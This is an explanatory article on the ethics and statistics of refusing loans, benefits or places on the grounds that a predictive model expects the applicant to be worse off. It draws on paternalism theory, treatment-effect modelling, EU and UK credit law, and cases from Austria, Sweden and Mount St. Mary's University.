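# Refusing credit, benefits or placements because a model predicts the applicant will be better off without them

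## What does it mean to refuse an applicant for their own good?

Lenders, public agencies and colleges use software to decide, or to recommend, who receives a loan, a benefit or a place. These allocative systems usually predict something about the applicant, such as whether she will repay, find work or finish the degree. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* that most of them rely on risk models that their makers judge by predictive accuracy. An accurate model can still fail to improve anyone's life. A newer idea is to predict how much the loan, benefit or place would improve the applicant's life, and to refuse applicants when the model predicts harm. A protective refusal is one whose stated reason is that the applicant would be worse off with what they asked for. Such refusals raise the question of when anyone may interfere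 with a person's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, for their own good. Philosophers discuss this question under the name of paternalism.

In a hypothetical case, an applicant asks a phone-based lender for a small loan at 18 percent interest a month. She is a competent adult who has read the terms and wants the money for rent. The lender's model predicts that in two years she will be worse off if she borrows than if she does not, so the lender turns her down and tells her why. Innovations for Poverty Action, a research non-profit, reports that the team behind a lending experiment in Nigeria is developing similar credit scores, which predict how likely an applicant is to gain from a loan.

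### Three reasons for one refusal

A lender might refuse an applicant because it expects to lose money on her. It might have a fixed pot of money and think that other applicants need it more, which is roughly how agencies ration housing for homeless people. Or it might refuse her to protect her, because it expects the loan to hurt her. Only this last reason requires an opinion about how her life will go.

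In practice, a refusal often serves both the lender's interests and the applicant's. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates consumer lending, divides creditworthiness into credit risk, the chance that the lender will not get its money back, and affordability, how hard repayment will be for the borrower. The FCA's *Assessing creditworthiness in consumer credit* (2017) described credit risk as "lender-focused" and affordability as "borrower-focused", and accepted that firms often combine them in a single assessment. The rule now in force, the FCA's *CONC 5.2A Creditworthiness assessment*, requires lenders to consider both, including whether repayments would have a "significant adverse impact" on the customer's finances. A borrower who cannot repay usually costs the lender money and suffers herself, so one low score can justify refusal on both grounds, and nobody at the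 firm has to say which one counted. The two do not always coincide, since the FCA also identified customers on whom a lender would make a profit even though the credit is unaffordable for them.

One way to find out why a lender refuses an applicant is to ask whether it would still refuse if it would lose nothing by lending to her and had enough money for everyone. If it would, the predicted harm to her is enough to make the lender refuse.

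The philosopher Kalle Grill argues in *The Normative Core of Paternalism* (2007) that most acts have mixed rationales and that the obvious ways of deciding which acts are paternalistic fail. If an act is paternalistic only when the person's good is the sole reason for it, a lender can avoid the label by adding any other reason. If the person's good must be the main reason, the definition leaves out refusals where a lesser concern for her was decisive, and it includes refusals that other reasons would have justified anyway. Grill reports a better test from Peter de Marneffe, under which an act is paternalistic only if it is fully justified when the person's own good is counted and not fully justified otherwise. So one should ask whether the refusal would still be justified if the lender ignored the applicant's welfare. Grill's later essay, *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons* (2015), treats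 opposition to paternalism in much the same way, as a filter that stops certain facts from serving as reasons.

A scoring rule shows how the two questions work. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023), a paper that uses the Nigerian data, has the lender approve an applicant when

(1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0,

where p is the predicted profit on the loan, w is the predicted change in the customer's welfare, and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on welfare. Set α at 0.5 and put both predictions on a common scale. An applicant with p = 2 and w = −4 gets a total of −1, and the lender refuses. Delete the welfare term and the lender approves, so concern for the applicant decided the matter. An applicant with p = −2 and w = −4 fails whichever term one deletes; the harm to her would be sufficient for a refusal, but it is not necessary. There is an awkward case that this formula leaves out, in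 which a lender would tolerate a small expected loss on a new customer, and would tolerate a small predicted harm to her, but will not accept the two at once. Asking only whether the refusal would survive without the loss gives "no" there, and yet her welfare tipped the balance.

The people who design such a score may have generous aims. With α at 0.1, the paper estimates, the Nigerian lender would give up 0.1 percent of profit for an 11 percent gain in average customer welfare, largely by lending to people it used to reject. With α at 0.5, the same rule also rejects a number of profitable customers who are not predicted to gain. Those rejections are protective refusals, even if the lender gives the customer a different reason.

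Several people contribute to each refusal, and they may have different reasons. A regulator may require affordability checks out of concern for borrowers, a lender may run them to avoid a fine, and the model's designer may only have been meeting a specification. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism by and towards Groups*, calls this the diversity problem. He proposes applying the word "paternalistic" to a particular reason for an interference rather than to the whole act, so the regulator's reason can be paternalistic even if the lender's is not. The stated justification can also differ from the motive. For example, a lender that dislikes small loans can cite the applicant's long-term interests in its refusal letter.

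### Dworkin's three conditions

The most widely used definition of paternalism is Gerald Dworkin's, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. One party acts paternalistically towards another, by doing or omitting something, if it interferes with the other's liberty or autonomy, does so without the other's consent, and does so only because it believes this will improve the other's welfare or in some way promote their interests, values or good.

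The consent condition is easy to meet. The applicant asked for the loan and agreed to nothing else. Dworkin's wording would cover her even if she never learned that a model had scored her welfare, since someone unaware of an act has not consented to it. The motive condition is also met if the lender expected to profit from her and had money to lend. Because this condition depends on what the lender believes, a refusal based on a mistaken prediction is just as paternalistic as one based on a correct prediction. The word "only" in the condition causes the problem Grill describes when a lender refuses for mixed reasons, and Dworkin himself asks whether the word is too strong.

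He finds interference the trickiest condition. In his example, a father doubts that one of his children can manage money, so he leaves the inheritance to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the first child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to say what liberty the father has taken away. The applicant has no legal claim to the lender's money either, and philosophers dispute whether refusing someone like her counts as interference.

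### Who will default, and who will gain

A risk score predicts what will happen to a person, such as default, if the lender grants the request. A treatment effect is the difference between a person's outcome if they get what they applied for and their outcome if they don't. The two can support opposite decisions, as the invented figures below show for the applicant and for a courier who wants a loan to repair his motorbike. Well-being is scored from 0 to 100.

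| Applicant | Chance of default | Well-being in two years with the loan | Well-being in two years without it | Treatment effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Courier with a broken motorbike | 45% | 52 | 44 | +8 |
| Woman who needs rent | 5% | 55 | 62 | −7 |

Suppose a courier takes out a loan that gets him back to work. He misses the last instalment but is still better off than he would have been on foot. A woman borrows to pay her rent, though her landlord would have waited for it. She pays every instalment on time, but only by cutting back on food and falling behind on what she owes her sister. A lender that looks at default risk would approve her and refuse him, while a system built to maximise welfare would approve him and refuse her.

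In the notation that Sharma and Wilder (2024), in *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, use, Y(1) is a person's outcome with the good and Y(0) the outcome without it. The individual treatment effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody ever observes both halves for the same person, so what a model can estimate is an average,

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x],

the expected difference among people whose recorded features are x. When the outcome is well-being, that estimate is a welfare score. Getting it from data takes an experiment or strong assumptions.

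Agencies that hand out help use the word "risk" differently from banks. A bank's default score predicts whether the applicant will default if given the loan. The "baseline risk" that Sharma and Wilder study is the expected outcome if the person gets nothing, and agencies often direct help to people for whom that forecast is worst. Each score covers only one of the two outcomes that must be compared to estimate benefit. Sharma and Wilder checked how well baseline risk tracks benefit in five randomised trials, ranging from capital grants for very poor Indian families to smaller school classes in Tennessee. In most of the trials, people at higher risk gained more on average, but the gains varied a good deal in ways that risk did not explain.

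Medical statisticians draw the same distinction. *A Conformal Selection Framework for Individual Treatment Beneficiaries with Auxiliary External Data* (2026) contrasts models built to answer "Who is high-risk?" with models built to answer "Who benefits more from treatment?", and warns that a treatment can help on average and still harm some patients. Conversely, a loan can harm applicants on average and still help some of them. Suppose a hundred applicants share the woman's recorded features, and the loan would lower the well-being of sixty of them by 10 points and raise that of the other forty by 5. The average effect is −4. A system that refuses all hundred because of that average denies forty people a loan that would have helped them, and it cannot tell the woman which group she is in.

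The Nigerian data suggest that cases like the courier's occur in practice. In *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare*, predicted profit rises with the customer's credit score, while the clearly positive welfare effects are concentrated among customers with low scores, whom a conventional lender rejects. These estimates come from one lender and from very simple models whose only input is the credit score. Lenders can also know a lot about profit but very little about benefit. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) used randomised loan approvals in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia to study what would happen if lenders chose customers by machine learning. Two of the three lenders could have raised their average profit margin by 7 to 9 percentage points, but they would have excluded more women and poorer households. The estimated effect on borrowers'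 incomes was too imprecise to support any conclusion.

### Better off when, and by what measure

For a loan like the applicant's, the short run is the few weeks or months in which she has the money and owes the instalments. The long run begins after she has repaid or defaulted, when later consequences have had time to appear, such as a damaged credit record, a job kept or lost, or savings that never recovered. A prediction about two years from now is therefore a long-run prediction. Researchers use the term inconsistently. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) uses "long-term" impact to mean the change after a single round of lending, partly because the wider economy may swamp the loan's effect over longer periods.

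A prediction that an applicant will be "better off" has to specify a measure as well as a date. Four measures are common. The most familiar is income, which researchers usually collect by survey alongside spending and savings. The second is credit standing, which lenders already record. The third is reported well-being, which comes from questionnaires about life satisfaction or symptoms of depression. The fourth is whether people get what they want, or what they would still want on reflection, and a rough survey proxy for this is whether borrowers regret the loan.

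The choice can reverse a decision. Liu, Dean and colleagues measure the borrower's welfare by her credit score, and in their simplest version the expected change is

Δ = c₊ρ + c₋(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the probability that she repays, c₊ is the gain in score if she does, and c₋ is the penalty, a negative number, if she defaults. Their model assumes that a refusal leaves the score where it was, so Δ is also the treatment effect. Say repayment adds 50 points and default removes 100. The courier, with a 55 percent chance of repaying, can expect to lose 17.5 points. The woman, at 95 percent, can expect to gain 42.5. Both rows of the table have changed sign. On this measure benefit simply rises with the chance of repayment, and a person who repays reliably but suffers for it drops out of view.

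Dworkin notes that if a person's good includes having the right to make her own decisions, then whether a refusal leaves her better off is partly a question of values. Any measure a lender could put in a spreadsheet, such as a forecast of income or mood, would then leave out one harm of the refusal itself, which is that it takes a decision away from her.

Different measures of benefit gave different results in the Nigerian experiment. *Instant Loans Can Lift Subjective Well-Being* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with a digital lender that approved a random half of participating applicants regardless of credit score, unless they were flagged for fraud, and held the other half to its usual threshold. Loans typically fell due after 28 days, at 15 to 22 percent interest a month. The researchers surveyed 1,618 applicants about three months after they applied.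 Automatic approval raised an index of reported well-being by 0.281 standard deviations, mostly through fewer symptoms of depression. The published version, *Welfare Effects of Digital Credit* (2025), finds that gain among applicants the lender would otherwise have denied. Income, spending and savings did not change significantly.

Approval raised a month's borrowing by 7.9 percentage points of income for applicants below the threshold, compared with an average of 9.8 percent in the group that faced the usual rules. Across the sample, 23 percent of borrowers defaulted at least once and lost access to further loans from that lender, yet 94 percent of respondents said they did not regret borrowing. A system designed to limit debt would have refused many people whom a system designed around the depression questionnaire would have approved. When the researchers called, borrowers still owed 46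 percent of the credit they had received, so neither the debt result nor the depression result settles a two-year prediction.

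## Where are applicants already refused for their own protection?

Protective refusals already happen, mostly in consumer credit. Lenders in the European Union and the United Kingdom must check that a borrower can repay before they lend. Public employment services in Austria and Sweden have built software that steers some job seekers away from support, mainly to make better use of public money. In 2015 the president of an American college planned to identify struggling first-year students and encourage them to leave. These cases involved predictions about repayment, employment or dropping out, and none of the decisions depended on a welfare score. Decisions based on the Nigerian team's credit scores would depend on one, but those scores are still in development.

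### The EU's duty to refuse

Stricter EU rules on consumer credit began to apply on 20 November 2026 under *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which member states have to write into national law. Article 18 requires a lender to assess the borrower's creditworthiness thoroughly before any agreement, "in the interest of the consumer, to prevent irresponsible lending practices and over-indebtedness". The lender may grant the credit only if the assessment indicates that the borrower's obligations "are likely to be met in the manner required under that agreement".

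The lender makes this prediction from the borrower's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and has to verify what she tells it. It may not use health data or anything from social networks, or rely on her credit history alone. Article 18 does not say how probable repayment must be to count as likely, so the cut-off in a lender's model has to come from elsewhere.

The directive makes no exception for a borrower who understands the danger and wants the money anyway. A positive assessment does not entitle her to the loan either. In the Council of the EU's text, the recitals, which explain the directive's purpose, state that the lender keeps its freedom of contract.

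A lender that expects to lose money on an applicant will usually refuse her even if EU law doesn't require it. The duty changes the outcome when the lender wants to lend, the customer wants to borrow, and the assessment indicates that she will probably not repay on schedule. The FCA found in Britain that such loans can be profitable. Refusing one is protective, whatever the lender's motive, because the reason legislators gave in Article 18 is the consumer's own interest. They may also have wanted to protect other people, since a borrower who sinks into debt can leave her landlord and other creditors unpaid.

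Many shops offer "buy now, pay later", which lets a customer pay some weeks after the purchase or in instalments, often without interest. Demokraatti's *Velaksi ostaminen muuttui nyt* (2026) reported that the new rules also cover this credit, so Finnish lenders must generally check a customer's ability to pay even when they charge no interest or fees. Finland's consumer authority warned that deferred payments can leave people with a less clear idea of their own finances.

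That reason is a form of soft paternalism, which overrides only choices that are uninformed or not voluntary. Hard paternalism may override informed, voluntary choices too. The Finnish authority worries about shoppers who have lost track of what they owe, but the check also applies to a shopper who knows exactly what she owes. If her income makes repayment unlikely, the lender has to refuse her too. The rule works as hard paternalism in her case if her own good justifies it.

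In Austria, the new law covers many interest-free arrangements and loans under 200 euros, which the old law exempted. The Handelsverband, the country's retail association, supports the aim of preventing over-indebtedness, but it warned in *EU-Verbraucherkreditrichtlinie* (2026) that stricter checks could prevent some customers from paying later, even at shops that still offer it. Some free, short deferrals remain exempt, depending on the size of the business, the payment period and whether a third party is involved.

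Germany tightened its checks on the same day, according to Tageblatt's *Neue Richtlinie bei Kreditvergabe* (2026). The Cyprus news agency CNA reported that the European Commission had opened infringement proceedings against 23 member states for failing to notify it that they had fully written the directive into national law. Austria, Finland and Germany were on that list but now have new rules in force, so the list does not reliably show where the duty applies today.

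### Britain and the United States

British lenders have a similar duty under the FCA's affordability rules. A firm may lend only if it can show that it assessed the customer's creditworthiness and took proper account of the risk that she could not afford the loan. She must be able to make the repayments from her income or savings without borrowing more, missing other payments she is legally bound to make, or seriously damaging her finances. A lender therefore has to consider how she would manage to repay, as well as whether she would. The FCA's remit grew to include buy now, pay later products on 15 July 2026 (PYMNTS, *BNPL Set to Come Under Supervision of UK’s FCA*, 2026).

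Since July 2023 the FCA has also imposed a broader Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. They must avoid causing foreseeable harm and must support customers in pursuing their financial objectives. The FCA's guidance weighs against refusing a competent adult because the lender predicts that a loan will leave her worse off. The FCA does not expect firms to prevent every harm, such as harm from a product's inherent risks when the firm reasonably believes the customer understands and accepts them. Even when a customer accepts the risks, however, a lender must still carry out the affordability check.

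In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 forbids lenders to make a home loan unless they determine, reasonably and in good faith, from verified information, that the borrower has a reasonable ability to repay. The implementing rule requires lenders to consider eight factors, including income, employment, other debts and credit history. Credit card issuers have a lighter duty to consider whether a customer can make the required payments.

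In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued such a rule for payday lenders, who make the kind of small short-term loan that the applicant in the hypothetical case wants. It argued that borrowers often could not foresee how long they would stay in debt. The Bureau revoked the part of the rule based on this argument in 2020, before lenders had to comply with it. By then it considered the evidence about borrowers' expectations too weak, and it gave more weight to the customers who would lose access to credit. The two decisions relied on different views of how well payday borrowers understand what they are choosing, a question that matters a great deal if only soft paternalism is acceptable.

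### Why an affordable loan can still be a bad one

A lender that checks affordability estimates what will happen if it grants the loan. In the simplest version it approves when

P(repays | loan, X = x) ≥ t,

where x is what the lender knows about the applicant and t is its cut-off. A lender using a welfare score would approve when the estimated treatment effect, τ(x), is zero or more. The affordability formula has no term for what happens to her if the lender says no.

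The example of the woman who needs rent money shows why this matters. In the original version, her landlord would have waited for the money. Suppose instead that he would have evicted her, and that the lender knows this. The figures are again invented.

| | Landlord would wait | Landlord would evict her |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that she repays | 95% | 95% |
| Well-being with the loan | 55 | 55 |
| Well-being without the loan | 62 | 40 |
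| Treatment effect | −7 | +15 |
| Decision on chance of repayment | approve | approve |
| Decision on welfare score | refuse | approve |

She is very likely to repay in both cases, so a lender applying the EU's test would probably approve her both times. A British lender might refuse her both times if it could see that she would have to cut back on food to pay the instalments. The British check covers more of her hardship than the EU's test, but it doesn't count the threat of eviction in her favour, even though that is her best reason for borrowing. An affordability check can therefore approve a loan that will hurt her and refuse one that would prevent a worse harm, such as eviction.

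The two predictions also cover different periods. A check on a one-month loan mostly covers one month of repayments, while a score that predicts the applicant's welfare two years from now must also account for what she does after the debt is gone. Far more can go wrong with the longer forecast.

The directive does let lenders consider one effect of the loan itself. According to the recitals, a lender financing someone's studies or exceptional health care may consider evidence that the credit will bring the borrower future income. The courier's case is similar, because his loan would put him back on his motorbike and earning. But the extra income counts only as evidence that he can repay, so a benefit that didn't raise his income, such as being happier, would not count.

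The directive mostly lets the borrower judge whether the loan is a good idea. Article 12 requires the lender to explain the agreement well enough for her to assess whether it suits her needs and financial situation. Article 16 obliges the lender to act in her best interests, by recommending suitable products from its range, only when it provides advisory services. The lender must also warn her if an agreement carries a specific risk given her finances. She can still take the loan after the warning if she passes the creditworthiness assessment.

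A European lender could still try to go further. Its duty to assess creditworthiness does not require it to predict welfare, but its freedom of contract allows it to refuse an applicant who passes. Limits on data would make this harder. Most of the well-being gain in the Nigerian experiment came from fewer symptoms of depression, and a European lender may not use an applicant's health data to assess her creditworthiness. It might instead train a model on other people's answers to a depression questionnaire, then use it to predict her symptoms from the income and expenses on her bank statements.

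### Job seekers in Austria and Sweden

Public employment services ration training and coaching, and some use predictions to do it. The Austrian service, the AMS, planned to introduce its system, known as AMAS or the "AMS algorithm", across the country at the start of 2021. According to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*, the software would have sorted unemployed people into groups with high, medium and low chances on the labour market. Most of the support would have gone to the middle group. Advisers would still have made the final decision, for example on whether someone got an expensive skilled-training course.

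*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech and colleagues, 2020) describes how job seekers were grouped. Those in the high group had at least a 66 percent predicted chance of 90 days' work within seven months. Those in the low group had less than a 25 percent predicted chance of 180 days' work within two years. Everyone else was in the middle group.

So job seekers with the best and worst prospects were the most likely to miss out. Those with excellent prospects would probably find work without an expensive course, while those with poor prospects might not find work even after one, and the money could do more for somebody else. Both are arguments for rationing courses, and neither implies that a course would make the job seeker worse off. The AMS's stated reasons were also about rationing. It said it wanted to allocate support more efficiently, and its head, Johannes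 Kopf, said the tool was meant to speed up help and get more people into work.

They are also weaker than they look, because the software predicted whether someone would find a job, but not how much a course would change their chances. Someone with a 20 percent chance of a job might have a 40 percent chance after training, while someone in the middle group might go from 50 to 52 percent. Spending most of the money on the middle group makes sense only if training helps that group more.

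Austria's data protection authority stopped the project in August 2020, objecting that AMAS lacked a legal basis and amounted to prohibited automated decision-making. The Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS that December, but a higher court ordered it to reconsider. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) reports that the Federal Administrative Court sided with the AMS again on 1 September 2025 because advisers kept full authority and could override the software.

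Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, interpreted the ruling as supporting the tool's continued use. But the ban had already forced the AMS to delete its data and almost everything it had developed, at a cost of about 2.5 million euros. Kopf has said that the AMS will not revive the project, and that today one would probably use AI instead of the old regression calculations.

Sweden's public employment service, Arbetsförmedlingen, uses a statistical tool to help decide who enters a programme called Rusta och matcha, or "Prepare and match". According to *Rusta och matcha* (Lundin, Sibbmark and Söderström, 2024), independent providers run the programme, and many participants have great difficulty finding a job on their own. Arbetsförmedlingen's *How we assess your suitability for Prepare and match* explains that the tool estimates a person's job prospects from how others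 with similar characteristics have fared. The inputs include age, gender, country of birth, education, municipality and any disability that reduces working capacity.

The tool makes one of three recommendations. It can classify a job seeker as suitable for the programme, along with the level of support the provider should give her. It can classify her as too close to the labour market, meaning she is likely to find work without the programme. Or it can indicate that she needs in-depth support, which the service then investigates further. An employment officer makes the overall assessment, based on the recommendation and everything else the service knows about her.

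Someone who is too employable is refused a programme she may have wanted because others seem to need it more, which is again rationing. The third outcome is closer to a protective refusal, because the service refuses a person one kind of help when it thinks she needs another, but it doesn't claim that the programme would harm her.

Arbetsförmedlingen describes its reasons differently to different readers. It tells job seekers that the officer is working out which support suits them best. In a report titled *Ökad kostnadseffektivitet i matchningstjänsterna* ("Increased cost-effectiveness in the matching services"), it wrote that the current version of the programme, introduced in April 2023, was expected to be cost-effective and to have differentiated payment levels. The agency may be sincere about both reasons, because sending people to the right programme usually saves money too. But if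 it refuses a job seeker who would gain a little from the programme, though not enough to justify the expense, the reason is cost, even if the agency describes it as suitability.

Arbetsförmedlingen reports no apparent systematic differences between women and men in the revised tool's calibration, meaning how closely its predictions match what later happened. The service had earlier found a potential gender-equality problem in its overall assessments of job seekers' needs, and responded with internal training and guidance for its officers.

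On 5 November, Kollega's *IMY granskar Arbetsförmedlingens AI-profilering* (2026) reported that the Swedish data protection authority, IMY, would examine whether the profiling is lawful and whether job seekers have been told about it. If they haven't been told, a person could lose a place without knowing that profiling contributed to the decision.

### Mount St. Mary's University

Mount St. Mary's, a small Catholic university in Maryland, is the case that best fits the worry about false kindness. In January 2016 its student newspaper, *The Mountain Echo*, reported that the president, Simon Newman, had wanted to use a survey of first-year students to find those likely to drop out. The university had presented the survey to students as a way to learn about themselves, and it included questions about symptoms of depression. Newman planned to get 20 to 25 students to leave by late September,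 weeks into their first term.

He defended the idea as being in the students' interest, arguing that a student who was going to fail did better to leave early than to take on debt for a degree she would never finish. The argument has some merit, because a year's tuition is a lot of money and some students do regret having stayed.

The university also stood to gain from early departures. American colleges report the share of first-year students who return for a second year, and prospective students and ranking compilers pay attention to it. A student who leaves before the college counts its new class is left out of the calculation. If 400 students in a hypothetical class of 500 return, the retention rate is 80 percent. If 25 of the students who were going to drop out leave before the count, the class shrinks to 475 and the rate rises to 84 percent, without any improvement in teaching or advice.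 In an e-mail that the newspaper quoted, Newman predicted that the departures would raise retention by 4 to 5 percent.

The target number makes the protective reason hard to believe. If the university had been thinking about each student's interests, the number encouraged to leave would have depended on how many were better off leaving. The deadline is more ambiguous, because leaving early would save a student money as well as help the university's figures. Staff objected, and the university never carried out the plan. Newman resigned at the end of February 2016.

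Even if the plan had been sincerely meant to help the students, the survey could not have shown whether those it identified would be better off at home, in a job or at another college, or whether they could have got through college with a tutor and a smaller course load.

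## How does a model work out that a refusal would help, and how sure can it be?

To justify a protective refusal, a model has to forecast how the applicant would fare both with the loan and without it. The Nigerian welfare scores derive from a simple version of this comparison in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu et al., 2018). The paper showed that a fairness rule, such as requiring a bank to lend to two racial groups at the same rate, can hurt the disadvantaged group, because a bank that lends more freely also lends to more people who will default, and a default damages the borrower's credit score.

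If a loan can hurt the person who receives it, a lender may have a reason to refuse people for their own good. Liu and colleagues sketched a rule based on this idea, in which a bank makes the loans that most improve a disadvantaged group's average credit score while giving up no more than a set amount of profit. In their credit example, the bank would lend to more of the group than a profit-maximising bank does, but it would still refuse people who were unlikely to benefit.

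### The lender's break-even point and the borrower's

The model pairs a formula for the lender's expected gain, u, with the first section's formula for the expected change in the borrower's credit score, Δ:

u(x) = u₊ρ(x) + u₋(1 − ρ(x))

Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x)).

Here x is the applicant's credit score and ρ(x) is the chance that someone with that score repays. If she repays, the lender's profit is u₊ and her score changes by c₊. If she defaults, they are u₋, which is negative, and c₋. In simulations with American credit data from 2003, Liu and colleagues assumed that repaying adds 75 points and defaulting removes 150. The expected change in her score is then zero when 75ρ = 150(1 − ρ), so ρ = 2/3. For anyone less likely than that to repay, the loan lowers the expected score.

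The lender's break-even point depends on how much it loses from a default compared with what it earns from a repaid loan.

| Lender's loss from a default | Lender approves if the chance of repayment is above | Extra refusals under a protective rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times its gain from repayment | 91% | none |
| 4 times its gain | 80% | none |
| equal to its gain | 50% | applicants between 50% and 67% |

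Most banks are closer to the first two rows, since a default can cost them the whole loan while repayment earns them only the interest. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan with a positive expected profit also raises the borrower's expected score, and they prove that a lender that maximises profit then does borrowers no harm on average. In that case a protective rule would add nothing, because the lender already refuses everyone the rule would cover.

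The case in the third row can also occur. A lender that charges 18 percent a month earns 18 on a loan of 100 repaid after one month, so a single default cancels the interest from five or six such loans. But if borrowers usually renew for six months, the lender collects 108 in interest before they repay, and its gain is about as large as its loss. Such a lender would approve the courier, who has a 55 percent chance of repaying, while a protective rule based on credit scores would refuse him, even though the loan makes him better off in the invented figures for well-being.

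Liu and colleagues draw an "outcome curve". A lender ranks applicants from most to least likely to repay and approves them in that order. For each share of applicants approved, the curve shows the average change in credit score across everyone who applied.

| Chance of repayment in the group | Expected change for each borrower in it | Average change across all applicants if the lender stops here |
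|---|---|---|
| 95% | +63.75 | +12.75 |
| 85% | +41.25 | +21 |
| 60% | −15 | +18 |
| 40% | −60 | +6 |
| 20% | −105 | −15 |

The curve rises as long as the next applicant to be approved can expect a higher score. It peaks at 21 points and then falls. A lender that loses four times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan stops at the peak. A lender whose loss and gain are equal also approves the 60 percent group, which a protective rule would prevent. Lending to everybody would leave applicants with lower scores on average than lending to nobody.

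In the 60 percent group, refusing loans raises the average but leaves most people worse off. If the lender refuses 100 of these people, 40 avoid a loss of 150 points each, or 6,000 points in total. The other 60 would have repaid, and each misses a gain of 75 points, or 4,500 in total. The average is therefore 15 points higher than it would have been with the loans. One could still defend the refusals by arguing that a default is disastrous while a missed improvement is only disappointing. But that is a judgement about how to weigh one person's loss against another's, and it doesn't justify telling each of the 100 that she is better off.

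### When refusal has a cost

All of these figures assume that a refusal does the applicant no harm. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a rejected application can lower a credit score, though only slightly compared with a default. They explain that the assumption can be dropped by replacing Δ(x) with the average effect of approval minus the average effect of refusal, which is a treatment effect.

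Suppose that refused applicants go to a worse lender and lose 30 points on average. The loan is then the better option for anyone whose expected change is above −30, so the borrower's break-even point falls from 67 percent to 53 percent. For the lender whose gain and loss are equal, protective refusals now cover only applicants between 50 and 53 percent. If refused applicants lose 37.5 points on average, there are no protective refusals left to make. A lender can't tell which case applies from its repayment records, because they don't show what happens to the people it turns away.

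### Building a welfare score

The Nigerian team got data on both sides of the comparison from an experiment in which randomly chosen applicants got automatic approval. A large enough difference in later well-being between those applicants and the rest is therefore probably an effect of the loans.

An experiment like this gives an average effect for everyone. To score particular kinds of applicants, the team used a causal forest, a collection of decision trees that estimates how an effect varies between people. Each tree uses recorded features to split the people in the experiment into smaller and smaller groups, so that the gap in well-being between those with and without the loan differs as much as possible from group to group. The team used the "honest" version, in which one part of the data determines the groups and another measures the gaps. This makes it less likely that a chance difference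 between groups will be mistaken for a real one. To score a new applicant, the forest finds the people who most often end up in the same groups as her and compares those who got the loan with those who didn't.

The final step is to turn scores into decisions. The rule from the first section, under which a lender approves an applicant if (1 − α)p + αw ≥ 0, comes from *Balancing Competing Objectives with Noisy Data* (Rolf, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020). All five researchers who built the 2018 lending model worked on the paper, as did two from the Nigerian experiment. They tried the method on YouTube videos and abalone fishing before anyone applied it to loans.

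The rule balances welfare against profit, so it does not always protect the applicant. With α at 0.5, a customer with a predicted profit of 6 and a predicted welfare effect of −4 gets a total of 1, and the lender approves her despite the predicted harm. A lender that wanted to prevent every predicted harm would also have to require that w be at least zero.

Rolf and colleagues show that the rule makes the best use of the two scores if both are well calibrated. The welfare score is well calibrated if, among all applicants with the same pair of scores, the average effect of the loan on welfare equals the predicted one. A lender can check this by running another lottery among people with similar scores. The check matters most for the lowest scores because, when estimates are noisy, these are low partly by chance. If a lender refuses everyone with a raw score below −5, the loan would probably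 have done them less harm than the scores suggested.

If the scores are wrong, the rule falls short of what a lender with perfect knowledge could achieve. Rolf and colleagues prove that the shortfall, measured in the same weighted mix of profit and welfare, is at most

(1 − α) × (average error in the profit score) + α × (average error in the welfare score).

If the profit score is off by 2 on average and the welfare score by 10, the limit on the shortfall is 2.8 when α is 0.1 and 9.2 when α is 0.9. The actual shortfall may be much smaller. But a lender usually knows far more about profit than about welfare, so giving welfare more weight means relying more on the less accurate score.

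### How noisy is a personal score?

The error in a welfare score can be large. Suppose the forest finds 100 people similar to the woman who needs rent money, half of whom got a loan. The borrowers average 55 on the well-being scale and the others average 62, so her welfare score is −7. If well-being typically varies by about 20 points from person to person, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, and the true average effect for people like her could plausibly be from −15 to +1. To bring the margin down to 2 points, the lender would need about 1,600 people like her, roughly the size of the whole Nigerian sample.

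Larger datasets have the same problem. Bodory, Mascolo and Lechner (2024), in *Enabling Decision-Making with the Modified Causal Forest*, studied the 2008 lottery in which Oregon offered people on low incomes a chance to apply for Medicaid, an American public health insurance programme. They used data on 23,527 people to estimate how much winning changed each kind of person's chance of visiting a primary care doctor within a year. The estimates ran from a fall of 13 percentage points to a rise of 37, with an average rise of 7. The standard error, which measures the typical size of the sampling error, averaged 10 points. Even the most negative estimate was therefore too close to zero to rule out chance, if its standard error was about average.

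Bodory and colleagues also used software to search for a simple rule that would maximise the number of people who saw a doctor. When places were unlimited, the rule it found gave everyone access. A system that refused each person with a negative score would have turned people away on evidence too weak to justify treating any group differently.

### Selective labels

Most lenders do not approve people at random, so their records can mislead a model. The outcome of a loan or placement is visible only for people who received it, which is known as the selective labels problem.

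Suppose a loan officer approves applicants with low credit scores only when they impress her in an interview, and 80 percent of those she approves repay. Of the low scorers she turns away, only half would have repaid. A model trained on her approved loans, with the credit scores but not her impressions, will predict that low scorers in general repay 80 percent of the time, and it will recommend loans for many people who would default.

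A welfare score can also go wrong because it depends on an estimate of how borrowers would have fared without the loan. Suppose borrowers average 60 on the well-being scale two years later and refused applicants average 50, so the loans appear to have helped by 10 points. But the officer chose people with steadier lives, who would have averaged 63 without the loans, so the loans actually lowered their average by 3 points. If she had instead favoured people in desperate need, helpful loans might look harmful in the records.

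Without a lottery, an analyst has to assume that the recorded features capture everything that influenced both the decision and the applicant's later life. The analyst also has to assume that applicants with any given set of features had some chance of approval and some chance of refusal. A strict cut-off violates the second assumption, because everyone above it gets the loan and no one below it does.

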